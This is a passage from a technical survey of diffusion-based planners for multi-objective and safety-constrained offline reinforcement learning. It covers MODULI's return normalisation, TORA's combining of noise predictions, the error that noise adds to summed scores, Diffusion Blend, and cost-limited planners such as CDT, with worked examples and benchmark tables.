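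The same transformer labels the training data and selects the plan, so its mistakes affect both steps. If it mistook a forward lean for speed, the planner would learn to lean forward when given a preference for speed, and the transformer would then select those plans.

AlignDiff also has no reward, so only the attributes distinguish good plans from bad ones. The instructions partly addressed this by telling the workers to mark a falling or shaking robot as less human. With humanness set to 0.9, the humanoid walked on both legs, and at 0.1 it collapsed and convulsed. The behavior at 0.1 matches the requested value, but a user is unlikely to have intended it.

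### Recordings labelled with preference weights

With preference weights, the user states how much each objective matters, and the planner finds the best behaviour. Training such a planner requires recordings of agents that pursue different trade-offs well. Zhu, Dang and Grover built the D4MORL benchmark to provide these recordings, and describe it in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*. It covers six tasks with robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. The half-cheetah, the swimmer and the walker trade speed against energy saving, the hopper trades running against jumping, and a three-objective version of the hopper adds energy. The ant's two objectives are its speeds along two perpendicular axes, so its trade-off is a choice of direction.

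An earlier method, PGMORL, had trained a set of policies for each task, each tuned to different weights. To record a trajectory, Zhu and colleagues drew weights at random, ran the policy whose weights were closest, and stored the drawn weights with the trajectory. They recorded 50,000 trajectories for each combination of task, weight distribution and quality level, using three distributions and two quality levels, for a total of 1.8 million. They left out weights that no robot could satisfy, such as putting all the weight on running and none on jumping for the hopper, which has to leave the ground to move.

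The expert data follow the chosen policy exactly. In the amateur data, random changes disturb its actions with a probability of 65%. (*FairDICE* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, gives the figure as 35%, so one of the two descriptions probably has the proportions reversed.)

These labels record what the researchers asked of a policy, such as a weight of 0.8 on speed, rather than any person's preference. They are also finer than the behaviour they describe. The ant has only about 70 policies for 50,000 draws, so on average about 700 different labels share one policy.

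PEDA, the family of methods that Zhu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns by supervised training to predict the recorded action from the state, the weights and a target return for each objective. MODT(P) is a transformer that takes recent history as input, while MORvS(P) is a simpler network that uses only the current step. Both output the next action without making a plan. When the transformer received the weights as a separate input, its actions hardly depended on them, so Zhu and colleagues attached the weights to every other input instead. On the expert walker data, the transformer's hypervolume (in millions) was 4.89 with the weights and 0.65 without them. The simpler network's was 5.14 with them and 5.10 without, so the benefit of including the weights depends a good deal on the network.

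### Requesting a return that some plan can reach

MODULI keeps PEDA's two inputs, weights and returns, and feeds them to a diffusion planner. Like Decision Diffuser, it denoises only states and uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions. The return input is a list g with one entry per objective. Each entry is the reward still to come, averaged over the trip. During training, the planner receives the weights and the return that each recorded trip earned. At run time the user supplies only the weights, so the system has to fill in the return.

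The obvious choice is the highest return for every objective. With a single objective this works, and Ajay and colleagues did exactly that when they set the normalised return to 1. Take the car's four plans again, with rewards for speed and energy saving of (9, 2) for A, (6, 6) for B, (2, 9) for C and (5, 4) for D. Scaling each objective from its lowest to its highest value in the data, which Yuan and colleagues call global normalisation, gives:

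- A: (1, 0)
- B: (0.57, 0.57)
- C: (0, 1)
- D: (0.43, 0.29)

A request for (1, 1) now means a trip as fast as A that saves as much energy as C. No such trip exists, and the planner was not trained on any input like (1, 1). The plan closest to (1, 1) is B, whichever passenger is asking, so the return input may steer the planner towards B for both passengers while the weights steer it towards a different plan for each.

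Zhu and colleagues had run into this problem with PEDA and handled it at run time, by fitting a model that predicts a reachable return from the weights. Yuan and colleagues instead changed the labels so that (1, 1) always means the best result among trips with those weights. They tried two ways of finding that result.

Preference predicted normalisation trains a network R(w) on the trips on the dataset's Pareto front. Given the weights w, the network predicts the highest return to expect for each objective. The method then divides each trip's return by the prediction for that trip's weights. For the late passenger's weights of (0.8, 0.2), the prediction would be about (9, 2), which turns A into (1, 1). For the relaxed passenger, it would be about (2, 9), which turns C into (1, 1).

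Neighbourhood preference normalisation needs no network. It compares each trip with the trips whose weights are almost identical and scales between the lowest and highest returns among them:

g' = (g − min g_near) / (max g_near − min g_near)

If the trips recorded near (0.8, 0.2) earned (9, 2) and (7, 1), those values become (1, 1) and (0, 0). The request for (1, 1) then matches a recorded trip.

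The repair isn't perfect, because the highest values can still come from different trips. For example, neighbouring trips with returns of (9, 2) and (8, 3) have a joint maximum of (9, 3), which neither reached. Keeping the neighbourhood small reduces this error. Yuan and colleagues set its radius to 0.001 for two objectives. If 50,000 trips are spread evenly over the weights, that leaves about 70 to compare, and most of those will come from the same policy. In the amateur walker data, the best trips clustered around (1, 1) after this rescaling.

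They compared the three kinds of normalisation by hypervolume, in tens of millions for the hopper and millions for the walker:

| Dataset | Global | Predicted | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, amateur | 1.58 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Hopper, expert | 1.48 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Walker, amateur | 4.02 | 4.94 | 5.03 |
| Walker, expert | 2.70 | 5.18 | 5.20 |

The prediction network falls behind on amateur data, where it has fewer good examples to learn from. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 223 trips on the Pareto front of the expert hopper data and only 52 for the amateur data.

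Global normalisation did worse on the expert data than on the amateur data, possibly because expert trips are all good for their weights, so the planner has few examples of how high-return and low-return trips differ under the same weights. On both amateur datasets it had the lowest sparsity, 0.04 against 0.20 for the walker, which would normally count in its favour. Yuan and colleagues explain that it produces similar behaviour for different weights. Solutions that bunch together have small gaps between them, so sparsity is of little use for comparing methods unless their hypervolumes are close.

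MODULI samples with classifier-free guidance, but the paper describes the unconditioned prediction in two ways. In the training formulas, this prediction receives the weights, so guidance amplifies only the effect of a high return. In the planning pseudocode, it receives neither the weights nor the return, so guidance amplifies the effect of both. A guidance scale of 1.5 also means ω = 1.5 in the formulas but ω = 2.5 in the pseudocode. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check the code.

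### Results on the complete data

Yuan and colleagues ran MODULI with 501 evenly spaced weight settings for two objectives and 325 for three. They compared it with PEDA's two methods and two other baselines from the same study, imitation learning (BC(P)) and conservative Q-learning (CQL(P)), both of which take the weights as an input. In the table below, "recorded" is the hypervolume of the policies that produced the data, and "best earlier" is the best of the four baselines, picked separately for each entry. The units differ between tasks, so values are comparable only within a row.

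| Dataset | Hypervolume: recorded | Best earlier | MODULI | Sparsity: best earlier | MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, amateur | 5.61 | 6.07 | 6.08 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Half-cheetah, amateur | 5.68 | 5.77 | 5.76 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Hopper, amateur | 1.97 | 1.81 | 2.01 | 1.61 | 0.10 |
| Swimmer, amateur | 2.11 | 2.82 | 3.20 | 1.03 | 9.50 |
| Walker, amateur | 4.99 | 4.98 | 5.06 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Hopper with 3 objectives, amateur | 3.09 | 2.77 | 3.33 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
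| Ant, expert | 6.32 | 6.36 | 6.39 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.79 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Hopper, expert | 2.09 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.84 | 0.09 |
| Swimmer, expert | 3.25 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 4.39 | 4.43 |
| Walker, expert | 5.21 | 5.14 | 5.20 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Hopper with 3 objectives, expert | 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.57 | 0.72 | 0.07 |

MODULI has the largest hypervolume in ten of the twelve rows, ties on the swimmer with expert data and is slightly behind on the half-cheetah with amateur data. Its gains on expert data are at most 4%, because the earlier methods already came close to the policies they learned from. Amateur data leave more room for improvement, and with them MODULI beats the best earlier method by 11% on the hopper, 13% on the swimmer and 20% on the three-objective hopper. It also exceeds the recorded amateur policies on all six tasks.

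The gains in sparsity are larger and hold in nine rows. Two of the three exceptions are for the swimmer. On the amateur swimmer data, MODULI's solutions cover more of the space but leave much wider gaps between them. The third exception is the expert ant, where conservative Q-learning has lower sparsity but a hypervolume of only 5.76.

Two details slightly weaken the comparison. Nearly all the baseline figures match those that Zhu and colleagues published, but they reported a hypervolume of 6.41 for MORvS(P) on the expert ant data, not 6.36, which would put it slightly ahead of MODULI. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had also already reported larger hypervolumes than PEDA on the amateur data, but MODULI's comparison omits that method. These datasets cover the weights thoroughly, and Yuan and colleagues did not use their slider here, a separate network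 they added for weights missing from the data.

### The price of labels and of new objectives

AlignDiff needs more human comparisons to learn vague attributes, which no formula can measure, than concrete ones. With 800 training comparisons instead of 3,200, the transformer's agreement with the workers fell only from 92.5% to 91.8% for speed, but from 87.6% to 79.3% for humanness.

MODULI's labels took no extra work to obtain in D4MORL because the researchers knew which weights they had given each policy. A carmaker with logs of ordinary driving would know the speed and energy use of every trip, but not the driver's weights, and couldn't work them out from behaviour alone. Of the car's four plans, A is the best for any speed weight above 0.57. A driver who chose A might have had a weight of 0.6 or 0.95, and neighbourhood normalisation would compare the trip with different neighbours in each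 case.

Longer lists of attributes are also harder to cover with training data. Even at ten levels each, the walker's five attributes allow 100,000 combinations. Its recordings yield 100,000 plan-length pieces, an average of one per combination, but real motions cluster in far fewer combinations. The planner therefore has to handle many combinations of attribute levels that were absent from its training data.

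Adding an attribute means repeating the training process. If AlignDiff's users wanted smoothness, workers would have to compare clips for it, the transformer would need a new output, and every recorded piece would need a new label. The planner would then need retraining, which originally took 500,000 gradient steps for the walker, compared with 3,000 for the transformer. The mask wouldn't help, because it only lets a user ignore attributes already on the list. For MODULI, a formula might compute smoothness from the old recordings, but if no policy ever gave up speed for a smoother ride, the data would contain few good examples of that trade-off.

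Yang and colleagues tried to shorten such retraining. They kept MODULI's return normalisation, trained one planner on five of the D4MORL tasks, and adapted it to the sixth with 1,000 gradient steps, whereas MODULI uses 200,000 to train on a task from scratch. The adapted planner did better than one trained from scratch for the same 1,000 steps. Adaptation still changes the planner's weights and requires labelled recordings of the new task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate what the planner learned about trade-offs from what it learned about movement in general.

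## Combining planners trained for single objectives

A planner that takes preference weights as an input needs recordings labelled with weights, and it has to be retrained for each new objective. Li and colleagues designed TORA ("Train Once, Realign Anytime") to avoid both the labelling and the retraining. They train one planner per objective, on data without preference weights, and combine the planners' noise predictions at run time.

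The preparation has three steps:

1. Pretrain a reference planner on the whole dataset. Like Decision Diffuser, it denoises only states.
2. Draw random pairs of trip segments from different recorded trips. For each objective, mark which segment earned more reward: the faster one for speed, the thriftier one for energy.
3. Make one copy of the reference planner per objective and fine-tune it on that objective's labels with DPO.

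A program makes the comparisons in step 2 from the logged rewards, and no person takes part.

For diffusion models, DPO works by comparing prediction errors. It adds noise to a segment τ and measures how much worse copy i predicts that noise than the reference planner does:

Δ(τ) = ‖ε − ε_i(τ_k, k)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(τ_k, k)‖²

A negative Δ means that the copy fits the segment better than the reference planner and treats it as more probable. With τ⁺ for the preferred segment, τ⁻ for the rejected one and c for a positive constant that includes β, training minimises

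log(1 + exp(c · (Δ(τ⁺) − Δ(τ⁻))))

This loss falls as the copy improves on preferred segments relative to rejected ones.

At run time the user supplies preference weights. All the copies receive the same half-finished plan, and the sampler replaces the usual single prediction with

ε̂ = w_1·ε_1(τ_k, k) + … + w_m·ε_m(τ_k, k)

The paper's pseudocode seems to have each copy finish its plan before the mixing, but the formula in the text mixes predictions at every denoising step. The difference matters because if one finished plan passes a parked lorry on the left and another passes it on the right, their average hits the lorry.

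### Why a weighted sum should work

Proposition 1 in the TORA paper justifies the formula. Each copy aims at the shared target for a single objective:

p*_i(τ) = p_ref(τ) · exp(R_i(τ)/β) / Z_i

Take logarithms, multiply each by its weight and add them up:

Σ w_i·log p*_i(τ) = (Σ w_i)·log p_ref(τ) + (Σ w_i·R_i(τ))/β − constant

The weights sum to one, so the reference planner appears exactly once, and the second term is R_w(τ)/β. The right-hand side is therefore the logarithm of the target p* for the weighted reward, up to a constant. Taking gradients removes the constant:

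∇ log p*(τ) = Σ w_i·∇ log p*_i(τ)

In terms of probabilities, the combined planner multiplies the copies together, each raised to the power of its weight. The car's plans A, B and C show the effect. Their rewards for speed and energy saving are (9, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 9), and the reference planner picks them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. With β = 1:

| Planner | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed copy | 87% | 13% | 0.1% |
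| Energy copy | 0.1% | 13% | 87% |
| Combined, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| Combined, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 62% | 37% | 1% |

With equal weights, the combined planner usually picks the balanced plan B, although each copy alone picks it only 13% of the time. Picking one copy at random to choose the plan would also give B only 13% of the time. Multiplying the copies' probabilities leads to a compromise because it favours plans that neither copy rules out.

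The proof assumes that each copy has learned its own reward R_i on the original scale, which is doubtful because a segment gets the same label whether it is faster by 1 km/h or by 50. The labels also always favor the faster segment, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gives two closely rated segments nearly equal chances of being preferred. No finite ratings therefore fit the labels, and the gap between two ratings depends partly on when training stops. The copies then learn something closer to a ranking than a reward. The algebra still holds for a weighted sum of the learned ratings, but a weight of 0.8 on speed may not select the plan that is best under 0.8 times the original speed reward. Hypervolume would not reveal this mismatch.

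### Why noise breaks the sum

Proposition 1 applies to finished plans, but a sampler spends nearly all its time on noisy ones. At step k, copy i estimates the score of p*_i after noising. The sampler needs the score of p* after noising, which generally differs from the weighted sum of the copies' scores, because noise blurs a distribution and blurring a product gives a different result from multiplying blurred factors. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) makes this point about diffusion models in general and shows that adding two models' scores leads to poor samples. According to *Diffusion Generative Modelling for Divide-and-Conquer MCMC* (2024), the sum is wrong even when every distribution is normal.

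A one-number plan is enough to see it. Planner 1 produces plans from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and planner 2 from one with mean 4 and variance 4. The user gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. For normal distributions, the weighted product adds up precisions (one divided by the variance):

- precision: 0.75/1 + 0.25/4 = 0.8125, so the variance is 1.23
- mean: (0.75·0/1 + 0.25·4/4) / 0.8125 = 0.31

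Giving planner 2 a quarter of the weight moves the plan less than a tenth of the way from 0 to 4, because planner 1 is more certain and each unit of its weight counts four times as much. A user who expects a weight of 0.25 to move the plan a quarter of the way will be surprised.

Adding noise with a variance of 3 raises the planners' variances to 4 and 7. The summed scores then describe a distribution with precision 0.75/4 + 0.25/7 = 0.223 and mean (0.25·4/7)/0.223 = 0.64. The true noised target still has a mean of 0.31, because the noise widens a distribution without shifting its mean. The noise removes most of the difference in certainty between the planners, so the less certain one gets more influence than it should. As the noise increases, the mean of the distribution described by the summed scores approaches 1, the plain weighted average of the planners' means.

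The sum becomes exact as the noise disappears, but by then the earlier steps have already moved the plan. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) derives the distribution such a sampler produces when the distributions being combined are normal with mean zero and the sampler adds no fresh noise. The final variance is the product of the separate variances, each raised to the power of its weight. In the example that is 1^0.75 × 4^0.25 = 1.41, instead of the correct 1.23. Solving the same equations for the means gives 0.68, more than twice the correct 0.31. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step corrects some of the error and ends with a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 1.33. TORA's update rule, as printed, has no noise term.

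The error vanishes if the planners have equal variances, because noise then leaves their relative certainty unchanged. In the earlier example of a car with normally distributed speeds, a linear rating shifted the mean speed without changing the variance, so copies trained on two such ratings would combine exactly at every noise level. The size of the error in TORA's sum therefore depends on how differently fine-tuning shapes the copies' distributions.

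### TORA on the robot benchmark

Li and colleagues tested TORA on the expert data from four D4MORL tasks, using 501 evenly spaced weightings, the same number Yuan and colleagues used for MODULI. They mainly compared TORA with other methods that train without preference weights, including the PEDA networks without their weight input. The table also includes Yuan and colleagues' published figures for MODULI and for the policies that generated the data. All values are hypervolumes, in tens of thousands for the swimmer and millions for the other tasks.

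| Task | TORA | Best baseline without weights | MODULI | Recorded policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.21 | 5.52 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| Half-cheetah | 5.71 | 5.59 | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| Swimmer | 3.17 | 3.19 | 3.24 | 3.25 |
| Walker | 5.16 | 5.10 | 5.20 | 5.21 |

TORA clearly beats the baselines on the ant. It is slightly ahead on the walker and slightly behind on the swimmer, and its lead on the half-cheetah is smaller than the spread between its runs (0.19). It stays within 3% of MODULI on every task, which is a good result for a method trained without preference weights.

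Li and colleagues compare the two methods by plotting their fronts, which largely overlap. They note a slight drop on the ant and suggest that MODULI benefits from training on weights similar or identical to the test weights. The noised scores may also explain the drop, because one copy of the ant's planner learns to run east and the other north, and both rarely produce the diagonal run that a compromise requires.

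The main results don't show how large the error from noised scores is, because they don't compare the combined planner with one fine-tuned directly for the same weighting, such as 0.5 and 0.5. TORA also benefits from how the D4MORL data was produced, even though it ignores the weight labels. The recorded trips come from policies tuned to many different weights, so the reference planner was trained on good compromises all along the Pareto front. Ordinary driving logs might contain far fewer of them.

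The paper applies the same method to a safety benchmark, with task reward and safety cost as the two objectives.

### The same sum in image models

Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) make the missing comparison for image generators in *Diffusion Blend*. They fine-tune one copy of an image model per reward and add the copies' denoising directions in proportion to the user's weights. Because the weights sum to one, this is the same as adding the noise predictions in those proportions. Unlike Li and colleagues, they start from the noised distributions and derive what the sum leaves out.

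They first prove what the exact correction would be. In the notation used here, the noised target has the score

∇ log p*(τ_k) = ∇ log p_ref(τ_k) + ∇ log E[exp(R(τ_0)/β) | τ_k]

The expectation is over all the finished samples that the reference model might produce from τ_k. This correction is not linear in the reward, so the correction for a weighted sum of rewards isn't the weighted sum of the separate corrections. Cheng and colleagues replace it with ∇ E[R(τ_0)/β | τ_k], which is linear, so the separate corrections can be weighted and added.

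The error from this approximation depends on how uncertain the final plan still is. Suppose a half-denoised plan could end with R/β equal to 0 or 4, with equal probability. The exact expression, the logarithm of the average exponential, gives 3.3, while the approximation, the plain average, gives 2. If β were ten times larger, the possible outcomes would be 0 and 0.4, and the two expressions would give 0.22 and 0.20. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that behaves similarly. The bound is small when the noisy sample already predicts the reward well or when little noise is left, and it can grow when β is very small. They warn that the method might fail if β is reduced drastically.

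Their main test uses the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two networks that rate images, one for how well an image matches its text prompt and the other for how attractive it looks. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the generator for each rating on 25 prompts about coloured objects, then tested on 1,000 new prompts. They also fine-tuned a separate model for each weighting of the two ratings, as a practical upper limit. The table gives the weighted reward, computed from the two average ratings they report.

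| Weight on matching the text | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.20 | 5.5 |
| Separate model for each weighting | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 11.1 |
| Diffusion Blend, one copy per step | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 5.6 |
| Averaged network parameters | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| Search with the rating (CoDe) | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 185.3 |

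Diffusion Blend achieves at least 92% of the improvement from separate fine-tuning, and all of it at equal weights. Averaging the parameters of the single-objective copies into one network, called rewarded soup, adds no computation at run time but works much worse. CoDe, which repeatedly picks the most promising of 20 partly denoised candidates, does slightly better than Diffusion Blend at a weight of 0.8 but takes about seventeen times as long to run.

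The approximation also worked when rewards conflicted. One reward favours images that compress to small files, which tend to be smooth with little detail, so it conflicts with the reward for attractiveness. At equal weights, Diffusion Blend reached a weighted reward of 0.59, compared with 0.16 for averaged parameters and 0.12 for CoDe.

These figures suggest that the error from noised scores can be small, but they were measured on images. The same networks supplied the training rewards and rated the results, so nobody checked whether a user who asked for 0.8 on text matching liked the outcome.

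The variant with one copy per step avoids the doubled running time. At each denoising step it picks one copy at random, with the preference weights as probabilities, and uses only that copy. The choices average out over many small steps, and Cheng and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinitely small steps the samples follow the same distribution as those of the full method. Switching between copies adds little overhead because they differ only in their LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a shared network.

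A planner with few denoising steps is further from that limit. AlignDiff, for example, uses ten, so an objective with a weight of 0.25 would receive 2.5 steps on average. In about 6% of plans it would receive none and would have no effect on the plan. Frequent replanning might hide this, but Li and colleagues run every copy at every step and have not tried the shortcut.

Another variant gives the user control over β as well. It mixes a fine-tuned copy with the reference model:

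ε̂ = ε_ref + λ·(ε_1 − ε_ref)

This has the form of classifier-free guidance and approximates a copy trained with β/λ in place of β. A λ of 0.5 halves the reward's weight, and a λ of 2 doubles it. In the tests, the average reward stayed close to that of models retrained for each λ.

### Correcting the sampling error

Besides accepting the error, one can sample more carefully, reweight the samples, or change the objective so that the sum becomes correct.

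More careful sampling uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes many small random moves until a sample settles into a given distribution. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* proposes making these moves at every noise level. In the two-planner example, the moves at noise variance 3 would settle around 0.64, which is the wrong mean for that level. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023) explains that this is acceptable because the chain only needs a gradual series of distributions that ends in the right one. At zero noise the sum is exact, so the last moves settle around 0.31. This method requires extra passes through every copy at every level. Wang and colleagues' stochastic sampling, which repeats each guided step several times, follows a similar principle.

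*Composing Diffusion Policies for Few-shot Learning of Movement Trajectories* (2024) is closer to planning. It notes that the exact score of the combination is intractable but still sums the scores, because it uses the resulting series of distributions to interpolate between two robot policies. *CMAD* (2026) calls the sum a crude approximation and replaces sampling from the product with a control problem.

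Reweighting keeps the summed scores but runs K samples, called particles, in parallel. At each step, Feynman–Kac correction computes how far the summed score differs from the required score and adjusts each particle's weight to compensate. It then duplicates particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. Soiffer and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional normal distributions, using exact scores and scores a network learned from 10,000 samples. The values are distances from the correct distribution, so lower is better.

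| Where the target lies | Particles | Exact scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training data | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Within the training data | 64 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Outside the training data | 1 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Outside the training data | 64 | 0.08 | 2.50 |

The correction works in both settings when the scores are exact, but with learned scores it helps only in regions covered by the training data. Outside those regions, the computed departure consists largely of network errors. The correction then duplicates the particles whose weights those errors inflate, which can make a combined planner worse.

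Soiffer and colleagues multiplied two distributions and divided by a third, which can move the target further from the original distributions than TORA's non-negative weights do. TORA's target can still favor a plan that each copy rarely picks. With β = 0.5 instead of 1, each of the car's copies would pick B only 0.7% of the time, while the correct combination at equal weights would pick it 80% of the time. The combined planner would then rely on the copies' predictions around a plan that both had learned to avoid. Soiffer and colleagues also found larger errors from combining separately trained models than from using one network that had learned all the distributions. TORA's copies start from the same reference planner, which may reduce this problem. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) raises the more basic concern that a trained network's output need not be the score of any distribution.

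Changing the objective is the approach of Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They ask each denoising step to maximise the reward expected if the reference model were to finish the job, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model's own step. If copy i takes a step with mean μ_i and variance σ_i², the best combined step has

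1/σ² = Σ w_i/σ_i² and μ = σ² · Σ w_i·μ_i/σ_i²

This applies the precision rule from the two-planner example to a single step. When all copies use the same step variance, the rule reduces to the plain weighted average that Diffusion Blend uses.

Zhang and colleagues criticise Diffusion Blend for an approximation error that is hard to quantify, and say that their own method introduces none. This is true for the objective they chose, but that objective uses the expected final reward, whereas the exact correction for p* needs the logarithm of an expected exponential. The approximation is now in the objective instead of the sampler, so the method gets no closer to sampling from p*. In their image tests, the method scored 0.61 for text matching and 0.26 for attractiveness at equal weights, against 0.38 and 0.04 for averaged parameters, and took about twice as long. They left Diffusion Blend out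 of the comparison because their two copies used different step variances, which it cannot handle.

### Adding and removing objectives

Separate copies are most useful when the list of objectives changes. To add passenger comfort, for example, a designer using TORA writes a formula for it, such as minus the average jolt, and uses it to score the recorded segments. The designer then labels pairs of segments by their scores and fine-tunes one new copy of the reference planner on them. If no formula exists, people could compare the segments instead, since DPO requires only a label for which segment in each pair is better. To remove an objective, the user sets its weight to zero, and the sampler can skip that copy.

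The data still limit what a new copy can do: if every recorded driver braked hard, the comfort copy has little to work with.

Inference takes more computation as objectives are added, because each copy with a non-zero weight adds a network pass at every denoising step. The weights also have to sum to one, so adding a third objective reduces the influence of the other two. With equal weights and the same β, each objective contributes half of its reward to R_w when there are two objectives and a third when there are three. If the objectives are largely unrelated, the plan then moves less towards each of them. The λ of Diffusion Blend could compensate by moving the combined prediction further from the reference planner's, at the risk of a larger approximation error.

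As Cheng and colleagues added image rewards at equal weights, the average gain per reward fell from 0.46 with two rewards to 0.45 with three and 0.41 with four. Over the same range, the gain fell from 0.45 to 0.38 for the variant with one copy per step, and from 0.14 to 0.05 for parameter averaging. For planners, Li and colleagues report results only for pairs of objectives, so it is not yet known whether performance on robot motion would decline as little with three or four.

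## Setting the level of safety: weights, risk levels and cost limits

A passenger can ask for a safer ride in three ways. A preference weight, such as "count safety more", sets how much speed the car should give up for a unit of safety. A risk level, such as "I accept a little danger, but not a lot", concerns the worst moments or trips rather than the average. Limits, such as "never use more than 3 kWh" or "stay a metre away from cyclists", must hold however much speed the car could gain by breaking them.

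Weights cannot express every preference of this kind, because a weighted sum can miss a balanced plan on the Pareto front. Suppose three plans score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for speed and safety. If the weights sum to 1, the third plan always totals 0.4 and one of the other two totals at least 0.5, so the third is never chosen. But if the passenger asks for the fastest plan with a safety score of at least 0.3, that limit rules out the first plan, and the third is chosen because it is faster than the second.

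If only averages matter, using weights has no disadvantage here. A car that chose between the first two plans at random each morning, with equal probability, would average 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than 0.4 on both. But about half of its trips would have a safety score of 0, and few passengers would accept that in exchange for a better average.

### Finding a weight that meets a limit

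Li and colleagues handled cost limits by looking for the right weights. They trained TORA, which adds up the noise predictions of single-objective planners, on six tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robots with safety rules. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for running in a circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region smaller than that circle.

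They compared TORA with four other methods. Plain imitation of the recorded trips had costs of 1.5 to 3.5 times the limit on all six tasks, so the table below leaves it out. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CDT, which takes the cost limit as an input. FISOR is a safe-learning method built on a diffusion model. OASIS uses a diffusion model to generate safe trips with high reward, then trains an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on them. Each entry gives the reward, then the cost as a multiple of the limit.

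| Task | TORA | CDT | FISOR | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.30 / 0.92 | 0.35 / 1.56 | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.27 / 0.00 | 0.84 / 7.56 | 0.44 / 2.52 | 0.13 / 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.70 / 0.94 | 0.73 / 1.36 | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 2.39 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
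| DroneCircle | 0.16 / 0.76 | 0.17 / 1.08 | 0.49 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

TORA and OASIS stay under the cost limit on all six tasks. TORA earns more reward than OASIS on the three Run tasks, though its lead on BallRun is smaller than the spread between its repeats. The two tie on BallCircle, and TORA earns much less on CarCircle and DroneCircle. On DroneCircle, FISOR earns three times TORA's reward at a much lower cost.

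These costs are averages over three repeats, so a repeat can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. TORA's cost on BallRun averages 0.92, with a spread of 0.22. If that spread is a standard deviation, at least one repeat must have exceeded the limit.

For each task, Li and colleagues ran TORA in the simulator with many pairs of weights, spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and kept the pair that earned the most reward while meeting the cost limit. On DroneRun that pair was 0.1 for reward and 0.9 for cost. The table therefore shows the best that TORA can do with the right weights. A user who chooses 0.5 for both without a search may get a robot that breaks the limit or one that is needlessly slow.

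To get the results in the table, that user would have to repeat the search, and some of the trials would exceed the limit. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a public road it would bring back the trial and error that offline training was meant to avoid. Anyone who records the cost of each pair of weights can look up which pairs meet a new limit, but only while the roads and the vehicle stay the same. The search also tends to pick weights whose measured cost is below their true cost, because a pair with a true cost of 1.05 can easily measure 0.95 over a few runs.

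### Planners that take the limit as an input

CDT needs no such search. It is a transformer that predicts the next action from the recent history, without denoising a plan. At every step its input also includes the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. A user might ask for a reward of 80 at a cost of at most 10. After an action that earns 2 and costs 1, the remaining reward becomes 78 and the remaining cost allowance becomes 9.

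The requested reward and the cost limit can conflict. Suppose the best recorded trip with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 80, and the user asks for 100 under the same limit. The network may then exceed the limit to get a higher reward. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add a copy of the 80-point trip to the training data, relabelled as if it had earned 100, so that the network learns to respond to an impossible request with the best safe trip. Yuan and colleagues handle a similar conflict in MODULI by rescaling the returns.

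Across five tasks with a normalised cost limit of 1, CDT's cost averaged 0.72 with relabelling and 1.54 without it. An ordinary decision transformer with cost added as an input averaged 4.42. A policy that imitated only the safe trajectories was safer than CDT, with a cost of 0.39, but its reward was 71, compared with 83 for CDT.

Liu and colleagues then changed the cost limit without retraining. CDT's cost followed the limit but levelled off when the limit was higher than any cost in the data. An imitation policy that took the limit as an input did worse at these high limits. Its cost went far over the limit on one task, and it lost reward on the others.

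In these tests CDT stayed within the limit on every task, including Drone-Run (0.58) and Car-Circle (0.85). Li and colleagues later measured 7.56 and 2.39 on tasks with the same names. They trained on a different collection of recorded trips, so whether CDT stays within a limit seems to depend a good deal on its training data. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a successor that adds a cost penalty during training and still lets the user change the limit afterwards.

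### A budget for every trip

CDT's formal goal is to keep the expected cost under the limit. A car that spends nothing on half of its trips and twice the limit on the other half meets that goal exactly. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, aimed for a limit that holds on each trip. Their planner, TREBI, is a version of Diffuser whose target is the shared target p* with the expensive plans cut out:

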